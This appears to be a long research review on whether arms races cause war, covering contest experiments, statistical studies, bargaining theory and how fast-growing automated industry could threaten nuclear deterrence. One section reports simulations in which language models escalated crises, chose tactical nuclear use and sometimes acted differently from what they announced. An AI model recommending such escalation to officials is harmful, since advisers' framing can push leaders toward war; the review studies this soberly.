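Players usually spend more than predicted. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed the research in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that spending in the median experiment was 72% above the prediction. At that rate, the two players would spend 43 each, or 86 in total. With three players, the predicted total is 67, and spending 72% more would bring it to 115, which is more than the prize was worth.

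The usual explanations are that players make mistakes, misjudge their chances, enjoy winning or want to do better than the other players. Sheremeta (2016) tested such explanations in an eight-part experiment and found support for all the main ones, but impulsiveness mattered most. How far the results apply to states depends on the explanation. Pleasure in winning could influence a national leader as much as a student. Simple mistakes should be caught by expert staff, and a government that takes months to pass a budget has time to reconsider an impulse.

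In contest experiments, overspending first rises and then falls as players' budgets grow relative to the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reports this pattern in data from 30 contests, in which earlier researchers had found that overspending also rises with the number of players. If states behaved the same way, automation might at first make them more wasteful in a dispute over something of fixed value, such as an island, but the waste would not keep growing with their output.

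### The dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which bids can far exceed the value of the prize. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing.

Suppose bids rise by 10 cents at a time, and Ann has bid 90 cents when Ben bids a dollar. If Ann stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids $1.10 and Ben stops, she pays $1.10 for a dollar and loses only 10 cents. But Ben now stands to lose a dollar, and he could reduce his loss to 20 cents by bidding $1.20 and winning.

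Ann faces the same choice however high the bidding has gone. Each new bid adds 20 cents to what she must pay and wins her a dollar if Ben stops, so it is worth making if she thinks his chance of stopping is more than 20%. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them.

The political scientist Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that careful players who know each other's budgets should not escalate. Suppose each has $2. A player who has bid $1.10 can jump to $2, which costs another 90 cents and can't be beaten. A rival who has bid a dollar or less would therefore not challenge a bid of $1.10, because the only safe bid is $2, which would cost at least another dollar. By the same reasoning, a player who has bid 20 cents would gain by jumping to $1.10. The first player should therefore open with 20 cents, and the other should stay out.

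This solution requires budgets to be fixed and known. Two states whose output doubled every year would find it hard to judge each other's limits, and each might hope to outlast the other. But the dollar auction exaggerates how much a state loses by coming second. A losing bidder gets nothing, whereas Germany still had battleships of some military value after it fell behind Britain.

### Games in which players can arm and attack

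In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) designed a game that more closely resembles an arms race. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, each player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. Either player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned from the lotteries so far and 90% of any later lottery earnings. If they had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both.

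The students bought rockets and launched strikes, even though a strike brought the attacker no money. Players who cared only about money, and trusted that the others did too, would never have bought rockets or launched strikes.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arms visible | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
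| Equal start, arms hidden | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

In the first version, players in pairs that stayed peaceful bought more than 10 of a possible 12 rockets, spending roughly a third of their lottery earnings. Among those who bought rockets in the two equal-start versions, 82% gave protection as their reason, and fewer than 5% wanted to attack. This is good evidence that fear alone can lead to heavy arming, even when neither side has anything to gain from war. But the students could buy only one rocket a round, so it is impossible to tell how many they would have wanted.

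Hiding the rocket totals greatly reduced strikes but not average spending. Players who could see the totals knew exactly when they could strike safely, and someone struck in 13 of the 17 pairs where one player got ahead. In the hidden version, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and no one in those pairs struck. This result is awkward for arms control, which usually depends on inspection. An inspection that reveals a small lead might tempt the stronger side to attack, although it could also calm a state that had overestimated its rival.

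In the version with trade, the two players also bargained over A$7 in each round, which they would lose if either struck. They nearly always split it equally. Trade reduced the share of pairs in which a player struck from 70% to 27%, but players who could trade spent about as much on rockets as those who couldn't. Abbink and colleagues conclude that trade reduces arms races as well as conflict, but their spending figures don't support the claim about arms races. Trade could therefore make states less likely to fight without reducing their demand for weapons from automated industry.

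Spending was clearly lower only in races with an unequal start. This was partly because early strikes ended many of the races, but even the peaceful pairs spent an average of only A$3.17 per player. Most of those pairs stayed at least one and a half rockets apart, whereas 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Evidently, a weaker player was a threat when about to catch up, but not after they stopped buying.

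Other experiments have changed what players know or how much damage war does. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) let players request inspections of each other's arms, refuse such requests or launch a surprise attack. In *The Costs of Conflict*, players first chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more often when larger arsenals made war more destructive. People are also less likely to choose strategies that lead to an arms race if they can talk beforehand.

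Talking has a similar effect on language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games. War broke out in 65% of games between two players, and letting them send each other messages lowered this to 42.5%. War also broke out in 81% of games with three players, and in every game in which two players knew there would be exactly ten rounds.

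In a single round of this game, attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does, because the best outcome is to attack a player who does nothing and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them values, so the models could not weigh several peaceful rounds against one successful attack. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the 65%. The game also has no arms to buy, so it can't show whether messages reduce demand for weapons.

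### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five models escalated and tended to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback, which teaches models to give acceptable answers. These models are now several generations old.

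Small changes to the set-up could have made the countries escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the simulation with a small model, Mistral 7B. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800 words, to ask each country to think privately about de-escalation before it acted, reduced the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's choices less random reduced it by 48%. Some escalation remained in every version, and the researchers ran each only ten times with one model, but the original prompt evidently had a large influence on the results.

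In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two rival states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

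At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, in limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its own level of escalation only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, which the simulation raised to represent an accident.

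The scoring rewarded escalation. In each turn, the state that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Some prompts also encouraged the models to use nuclear weapons. In one scenario, each model's prompt stated that failing to act first "means certain destruction" and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of what the models would recommend in a crisis where restraint could succeed.

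But the scoring can't explain why the models behaved so differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the change is large enough to suggest that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

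The simulation's main limitation for studying demand for arms is that the models couldn't buy any. Each state began with a fixed arsenal that only shrank during the fighting. The simulation can therefore show how models use the weapons they have, but not whether they would ever stop buying more if they could.

A much larger test, in which models had no territory to win, found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or conflict, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The length of Payne's games explains only part of the difference. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games, but the three models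 in Payne's study used them in 64% to 86% of their games.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by up to 8 percentage points. The language of a prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

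The benchmark also included questions about whether states should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM and Gemini chose refusal about 70% of the time, but having only two options, cooperating or refusing, probably made the models look more hostile to arms control than they were. When the researchers repeated a sample of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and every time they proposed cooperation with conditions attached.

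### How far the results apply to governments

The effect of changing a game's rules is more likely to carry over to states than the amount players spend is. Fear can make both students and governments arm, and a visible lead can tempt either to attack. But the 72% overspending in contests depends on who is playing and whose money they are using. For example, players spend less when they have earned the money first.

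Governments usually have to tax or borrow to buy arms. If a state owned its robots and factories, its leaders might behave more like students given money by an experimenter. This is speculative, since even a very rich government would have other uses for its output.

Institutions can also correct individual errors. Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang found in 2010 that pairs of players who decided together bid 25% less than individuals. If that reduction applied to the median experiment, spending would still be about 29% above the prediction. Larger organisations face pressures that were absent from these student experiments, including lobbying by manufacturers and the kind of rivalry between the American armed services that helped to enlarge the nuclear stockpile.

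A government can spend a year debating its budget, which makes impulsive arming less likely. In a nuclear crisis, however, its leaders might have only minutes to decide, so they may still attack on impulse. The stakes are also much higher than in the experiments. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that a student's strike, which does a stranger minor harm, is not the same as destroying a country. Leaders who expect millions of deaths might be far more cautious than the students, or far more afraid of waiting.

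The results for language models matter most directly if governments use the models as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, but a model could still shape the options leaders see. An official who described a rival's new factories as a threat to national survival might get more aggressive advice than one who described them neutrally. Officials could at least find out how much the wording affected the advice by asking the same question in several ways.

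## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Since the late 1970s, political scientists have compared historical disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not, and counted how many of each became wars. Most have used lists of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The early results differed enormously, mainly because researchers disagreed about how to define an arms race and how to count wars.

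### Wallace and Diehl

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each state's arms spending, took the rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' rates together. A high product counted as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

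Wallace meant the product to be high only when both states were arming quickly. But the product is the same when both states increase their spending by 10% a year as when one increases it by 50% and the other by 2%, which is hardly a race. Wallace also counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars separately, and critics pointed out that these pairs supplied most of the evidence.

Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes and counted an arms race only if both states' military spending had grown by at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute. Among 86 major-power disputes between 1816 and 1970, three of the 12 that followed an arms race became wars (25%), as did ten of the other 74 (14%). If arms races made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The result did not change when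 Diehl allowed for differences between the two centuries and for build-ups by only one side.

The table starts from Diehl's counts and shows how one coding choice can change the result. If one of the three wars after an arms race had two allies on one side and three on the other, counting every pair of opponents separately would turn it into six wars.

| | Arms race before the dispute | No arms race |
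|---|---|---|
| War | 3 (or 8, counting every pair) | 10 |
| No war | 9 | 64 |

The share of arms races that end in war rises from 25% to 47%, and by the usual statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is now below one in 500. But the test assumes the six wars were independent, whereas allies usually enter a war because of each other. Wallace's 82% is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

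### Sample's reconciliation

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying two measures of arms races, Diehl's and one by a critic named Horn, to several lists of disputes. Arms races were significantly associated with war in every combination of measure and list. For example, with Diehl's measure and a list of 257 major-power disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%).

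Sample's 26% is almost the same as Diehl's 25%. The link became clear because the list was three times as long and because fewer of the disputes without a race became wars. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. This suggests that the earlier studies' follow-up period was too short. But a longer period also gives hostile states that weren't racing more time to go to war, so a fair comparison would cover both groups over the same five years.

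In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) argued that leaders who believe in meeting threats with strength react more dangerously to a dispute when both sides are arming. Sample's statistical model also included territory, the burden of defence spending, the distribution of power and nuclear weapons. In a literature review, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that Sample's link between arms races and war among major powers holds only before 1945.

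Nuclear deterrence gives leaders more reason to back down, since war could destroy their cities, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Sample's *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002) extended the research to smaller states, most of which have no nuclear weapons. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, the difference between the two periods largely remained. Some of these states had nuclear-armed allies, but other changes after 1945, such as the superpowers' control over their allies, may also have mattered.

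### Whether arms races deter disputes

A list of disputes omits any that arms races deterred, so it can make races look dangerous even if they prevent war. Suppose 100 pairs of states race and 100 similar pairs do not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, two of which become wars, and the others have 40 disputes, four of which become wars. A study of these disputes would find that 20% escalate after a race and 10% otherwise, even though racing halved the number of wars.

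*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. It covered strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Its list contains 71 races, according to the documentation for peacesciencer, a software package that distributes it. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. The result held in a model that treated the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps.

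Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals show a similar pattern, although the measure of build-ups is provisional. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a build-up by both sides, 20 (21%) became wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 180 (8%) of the other 2,229. War was therefore about two and a half times as likely after a build-up by both sides. Arms races seem to be a useful warning sign, but 90% of the wars had no such build-up before them, so preventing every arms race would still have left most of these wars.

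### Whether rivalry explains both

Two states that have been enemies for decades are likely to arm against each other and also likely to fight, even if the arming does not contribute to the fighting. Soon after Sample's reconciliation, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

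In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined the link between arms races and war using data from 1816 to 2000. They disagreed with Sample about how much of the link remains after accounting for rivalry. Nioutsikos and colleagues summarise this research as finding that arms races play a secondary but still important role in bringing rivals to war. In 2012 Sample separated disputes between rivals from those between other states, using three definitions of rivalry, and found that build-ups raised the risk of war in both groups, mainly before 1946.

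The disagreement is partly about how to define rivalry. Some researchers identify rivals by how often they have had disputes, so two states that arm, clash repeatedly and finally fight would count as rivals partly because of the clashes. If the arms race caused those clashes, controlling for rivalry would hide some of the arms race's effect. Measures of strategic rivalry avoid this problem by relying on what leaders thought of each other, but they are harder to reproduce.

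The definition of an arms race also strongly affects the results of studies of single rivalries. Nioutsikos and colleagues looked for periods when Greece and the Ottoman Empire were both raising military spending faster than their average for that stage of the rivalry. Of the 14 disputes between 1866 and 1924, only one began during the single such period they found, from 1910 to 1913. When they counted any sustained increase by both states, between 40% and 57% of the disputes began during a build-up.

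### The newest study of military spending

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found more support for deterrence. They studied 161 countries over 75 years and 299 conflicts, mostly civil wars, that each caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year. A country that raised its military spending by 12% was no more likely to be in a conflict over the next few years. In the long run, its risk was about 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 26%.

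That decline came entirely from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups. Military spending had no clear effect on wars between states in this part of the study, so the 0.6-point decline is weak evidence that spending prevents war between great powers. Democracies that spent more had less conflict later, while autocracies that spent more had slightly more. Spending also made conflicts deadlier. A 12% increase by all participants was linked to 1.8% more battle deaths a year.

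Benmelech and Monteiro then examined pairs of countries, which bears more directly on arms races. A pair's combined spending had no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries, but only 40 such conflicts had usable data. When they added indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, an 11% increase in the pair's spending was followed ten years later by a fall of about 5% in the probability of conflict, or from 2% to about 1.9% for a pair at average risk.

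This does not directly contradict the earlier studies, because total spending is a poor measure of an arms race. If the United States increased its spending by 11% and a much smaller rival did nothing, the pair's total would rise by nearly as much as if both had armed. The main sample also excludes pairs that never came into conflict during the period, so it misses cases in which deterrence always worked. The data begin in 1948, after the period in which Sample found the strongest link.

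In a commentary on European rearmament, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) says that sustained build-ups statistically raise the risk of war, but that the effect depends on other conditions. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement errors in military spending records threaten the validity of existing findings. Tests that depend on whether spending grew by 7% or 9% in a given year are especially sensitive to such errors.

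### Arming because war is likely

The main difficulty with all these studies is that states arm when they expect war. Suppose that 100 disputes are between bitter enemies and 200 are between states with minor quarrels. Bitter enemies go to war in 30% of their disputes and the others in 5%, whether they arm or not. If 60 of the disputes between bitter enemies and 20 of the others follow an arms race, the totals are as follows:

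- After a race, 19 of 80 disputes become wars (24%).
- Without a race, 21 of 220 become wars (10%).

That gap is close to the one Sample found, although arming has no effect in the example. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing states with similar power, territorial disputes and histories of hostility, but they can't observe everything that makes a government expect an attack. For instance, secret intelligence about a rival's plans might lead a government to buy more weapons but would not appear in any dataset.

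The conditions that lead to arms races also resemble those that lead to war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats a race as a way for uncertain states to learn about each other, and reports that races are most likely when states compete over something important. Such states would be more likely to fight even if neither could buy more arms.

Benmelech and Monteiro argue that this problem strengthens their result. If countries spend more because they expect conflict, spending should look more dangerous in the data than it is, so finding no increase in conflict suggests that spending does not cause any. This argument is reasonable if fear of conflict is the main source of bias. It would fail if, for example, governments tended to spend more when they were becoming richer or more stable in ways that also made conflict less likely.

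Causation can also run in both directions, and *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) lists ways in which it might. Equal arming by both sides makes peace less attractive, as in Fearon's model, and reduces the extra cost of going to war, because the states have already paid for many of the weapons. War makes the participants arm more while it lasts, but a decisive victory can reduce the need for arms afterwards. Researchers who measured spending too close to the outbreak of war would therefore mistake mobilisation for an arms race, and those who measured it too early might miss the race.

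Case studies can sometimes reveal effects of arms races that correlations miss. Before the First World War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts that would arrive before the ships Greece had ordered in reply. Nioutsikos and colleagues recount that Greek leaders then seriously explored attacking first. The world war began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. The arms had given Greece a reason to consider war, but a table of races and wars would not count this race as having caused one.

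### Glaser's two kinds of arms race

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming was the best way for a state to protect itself. If a state faces a dangerous rival and has no better option, arming is rational even if it provokes a war. A build-up that does not suit the state's situation, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely. Suboptimal arming can result from a mistaken view of the rival or from domestic interests, such as arms manufacturers that want orders.

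The race itself causes harm only in the second case, since in the first the danger comes from the rival. A two-by-two table puts both in the same column, so a particular government could not decide whether to arm from even a perfectly measured average effect. That decision would require working out what would have happened if the state had bought fewer weapons, negotiated, or bought weapons better suited to defence.

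That judgement is difficult and prone to hindsight bias, because a historian who knows that a race ended in war may be too ready to call it a mistake. Some cases are clearer. For example, Soviet manufacturers delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, which is hard to explain as a careful response to danger.

Suboptimal arming is wasteful even if it never leads to war. Coe and Dalton estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008, valuing each life lost at 150 times income per person in the victim's country. But those years included no war between great powers, and one nuclear war could reverse the comparison. The estimate is therefore a better reason to limit wasteful arming than to worry less about war.

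### What past cases can tell us about yearly doubling

No country in these studies doubled its economic output every year. Some more than doubled their military spending in a year, as the United States did in 1941, but only by moving resources out of civilian use, which requires a visible political decision. A state whose output doubled every year could double its military spending each year without spending a larger share of its output on arms.

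The usual definitions of an arms race would then stop being useful. Spending that doubles every year far exceeds Diehl's threshold of 8% annual growth, so every pair of automated economies would appear to be racing, including close allies. Researchers would need to look instead at changes in the arms share or at which weapons each state bought. Nioutsikos and colleagues compare spending with its normal growth, which would help, but they also measure the quality of forces by spending per soldier, which would become meaningless as robots replaced soldiers.

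Estimates based on slow growth in military spending also produce absurd results when applied to very fast growth. In Benmelech and Monteiro's main result, a 12% rise in spending lowers the long-run risk of conflict by 0.6 percentage points. If that relationship continued to hold, each doubling would lower the risk by about 3.7 points, and eight doublings would take the average country's risk below zero. Their method also compares each country with others in the same year, so it cannot show what would happen if all of them armed at once.

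The evidence on nuclear powers is thin as well. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but most are not serious rivals, and few have been in an arms race. Even if 20 disputes after such races had all ended without war, that record would be compatible with a true risk of up to about 14% per dispute. The weak link between races and war since 1945 is therefore encouraging, but it does not rule out a substantial risk in any one crisis. It also comes from a period when no nuclear power expected a rival to have several times its industrial output within a few years.

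Past studies would also miss much of a race in convertible capacity, because they measure military spending and personnel. If two states put off buying weapons until war seemed close, the data would show little of the race until the last few months. A study that required three years of rapid military growth would then classify the war as one without an arms race, even if the states' fear of each other's factories had caused the war.

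## How a fast shift in industrial power could lead to war

War destroys much of what states compete for, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the division that a war would probably produce. Fear of a rival's factories is therefore not enough to explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One of the answers depends on how fast power shifts from one state to another, the factor that automated industry could change most.

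### Why states fight when both could gain from a settlement

An imbalance of power is not enough to make states fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. If A's chance were 90%, both would prefer any division that gives A between 80 and 100. The range is still 20 wide because its width equals the two sides' combined cost of war.

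States may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%. If each expected fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute, A would demand at least 70% and B at least 50%, which adds up to more than the whole. Talking may not settle the disagreement, since each side has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

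States may also fight because a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, which is called a commitment problem. Its rival may then start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose two states share a prize of 100 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war in the first period would get the whole prize in all ten periods, but each side would lose 100 by fighting. A declining state with a 60% chance of winning can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 from fighting immediately.

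If the declining state's chance of winning then falls to 20%, the rising state could fight in the second period and expect 0.8 × 900 − 100 = 620. The rising state will not settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most 280 of the remaining 900. Even if it also received all of the first period's prize, peace would give it only 380, so it fights in the first period. The rising state would promise more to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

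If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 55%, the rising state could expect just 305 from fighting in the second period. Peace could then give the declining state up to 695, so it has no reason to fight. If the chance falls to q, peace can give the declining state up to 200 + 900q, so in this example it fights only if q is below one third.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% in four steps of ten percentage points. The rising state's best time to fight would be the fourth period, when it could expect 0.7 × 700 − 100 = 390. It should therefore accept a settlement worth 390, which leaves up to 610 for the declining state. The same total shift in power leads to war if it happens at once but not if it takes four periods.

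Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several causes of war that seem different. These causes include the advantage of striking first and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger in later disputes.

### What yearly doubling would change

If output doubles every year, a state that automates two years after an equal rival produces a quarter as much as the rival. Suppose arms keep pace with production and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, as in the contest model with m = 1. The later state's chance then falls from 50% to 20%. If this drop came between the first and second periods of the example, the later state could expect 400 from fighting at once and at most 380 from peace, so it would fight. If output doubled every thirty years instead, a two-year lead would lower the later state's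 chance only to about 49%, and peace could give it up to 640.

The difference between 400 and 380 is small, and less extreme assumptions would reverse it. If only a fifth as much were at stake and war cost the same, the later state could expect to gain nothing from fighting. The balance of arms would also shift more slowly than the balance of production, because a state with large stocks of weapons keeps them when its rival builds new factories.

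*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, includes differing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main risk is a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Bargaining theory suggests that although a short race gives states less time to misjudge each other, it also worsens the commitment problem by packing the shift in power into fewer years.

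### Whether automated industry could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than the example assumes. When the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%, peace becomes possible if war would do at least 160 in damage to each side, or 16% of everything at stake. Losing several cities would surely be worse than that. Preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore much more plausible if one of them believes it could avoid retaliation.

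Shulman worries about a lead of only a year or two because of the number of machines the leading state could build. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a state whose output had grown by many orders of magnitude could build thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. It could also send very small drones behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons.

This depends on growth much faster than Binder's estimates. If output doubled every month, a one-year lead would give a state 4,096 times its rival's production. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it only four times as much, and the weaker state could offset part of that gap by devoting a larger share of its output to missiles.

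Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a lead in AI could threaten deterrence by the mid-2030s even without better robots. AI would do the engineering and paperwork that account for much of the cost of missiles and satellites. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making an attack easier to contemplate. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build these systems.

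Going by Pimpale's own figures, AI would probably not make missile defence cheap enough. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, which would make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, but the defender would still need several interceptors for each missile. Pimpale's alternative price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic, because production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. Making all research and administration free would therefore cut costs only by a factor of two or three. Fully automating factories and suppliers might save much more.

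However cheap interceptors became, building more of them might not be enough to stop every incoming warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale. With 4,400 of them, or 11 for each of 400 incoming warheads, it would have a 94% chance of stopping every warhead if each interceptor succeeded or failed independently. But interceptors of the same design could all fail for the same reason. If there were a 10% chance that decoys would fool all of them, the chance of stopping every warhead could not exceed 90%, no matter how many interceptors the United States had.

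*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that decoys are a serious problem because interceptors that meet missiles in mid-flight can't distinguish them from warheads. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released any decoys. But the defender would have to spread these interceptors around the planet, and a rival could overwhelm those within reach by launching many missiles at once from a small area.

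Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection argues that AI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Nobody could rehearse such an operation against the real target, so even a superhuman AI couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, or keep missile submarines in large inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

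A state that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or hide them in the sea. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. These methods would make an attacker less certain of success, but a hidden bomb might explode by accident or start a war if the rival discovered it.

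Submarines and countermeasures are good reasons to doubt that a two-year lead would let one great power safely disarm another, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that a crisis could lead to war. Fearon thinks that a planned first strike is unlikely but that leaders in a crisis might each fear the other was about to strike. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, leaving less time to recognise a false alarm.

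Uncertainty about whether powerful AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war can still mean a higher expected risk. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, on a first look, powerful AI might be as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the present risk were 1% a year, it would become either 0.1% or 10%, for an average of about 5%.

If nuclear arsenals stay secure, an industrial lead gives a state much less power over nuclear rivals. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of destruction. A poorer state may accept more risk than a richer one if it cares more about the outcome. Nikita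 Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that nuclear deterrence is the ultimate check on power gained through AI.

A government that accepted this view would have less reason to match its rival's factories but more reason to buy submarines, decoys and other protection for its nuclear arsenal. It might still want conventional forces for disputes over territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to keep.

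### Wars without soldiers

Automation might also make war politically easier, because a government could fight without losing soldiers. When Shulman described disarming a rival without casualties on either side, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the lack of casualties might substantially increase willingness to do it.

Lower costs do make bargaining harder. If war cost neither side anything, a state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 60% to 55% could expect 600 from fighting and at most 595 from peace. Even this small decline would then be enough to cause a war, although it wasn't when fighting cost each side 100.

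Even if machines did much of the fighting in a war between industrial powers, missiles would hit cities and power stations, and trade would stop. The war in Ukraine has killed very large numbers of people even though drones do much of the fighting. Automation would reduce casualties most in places where few people live, such as the open ocean or space.

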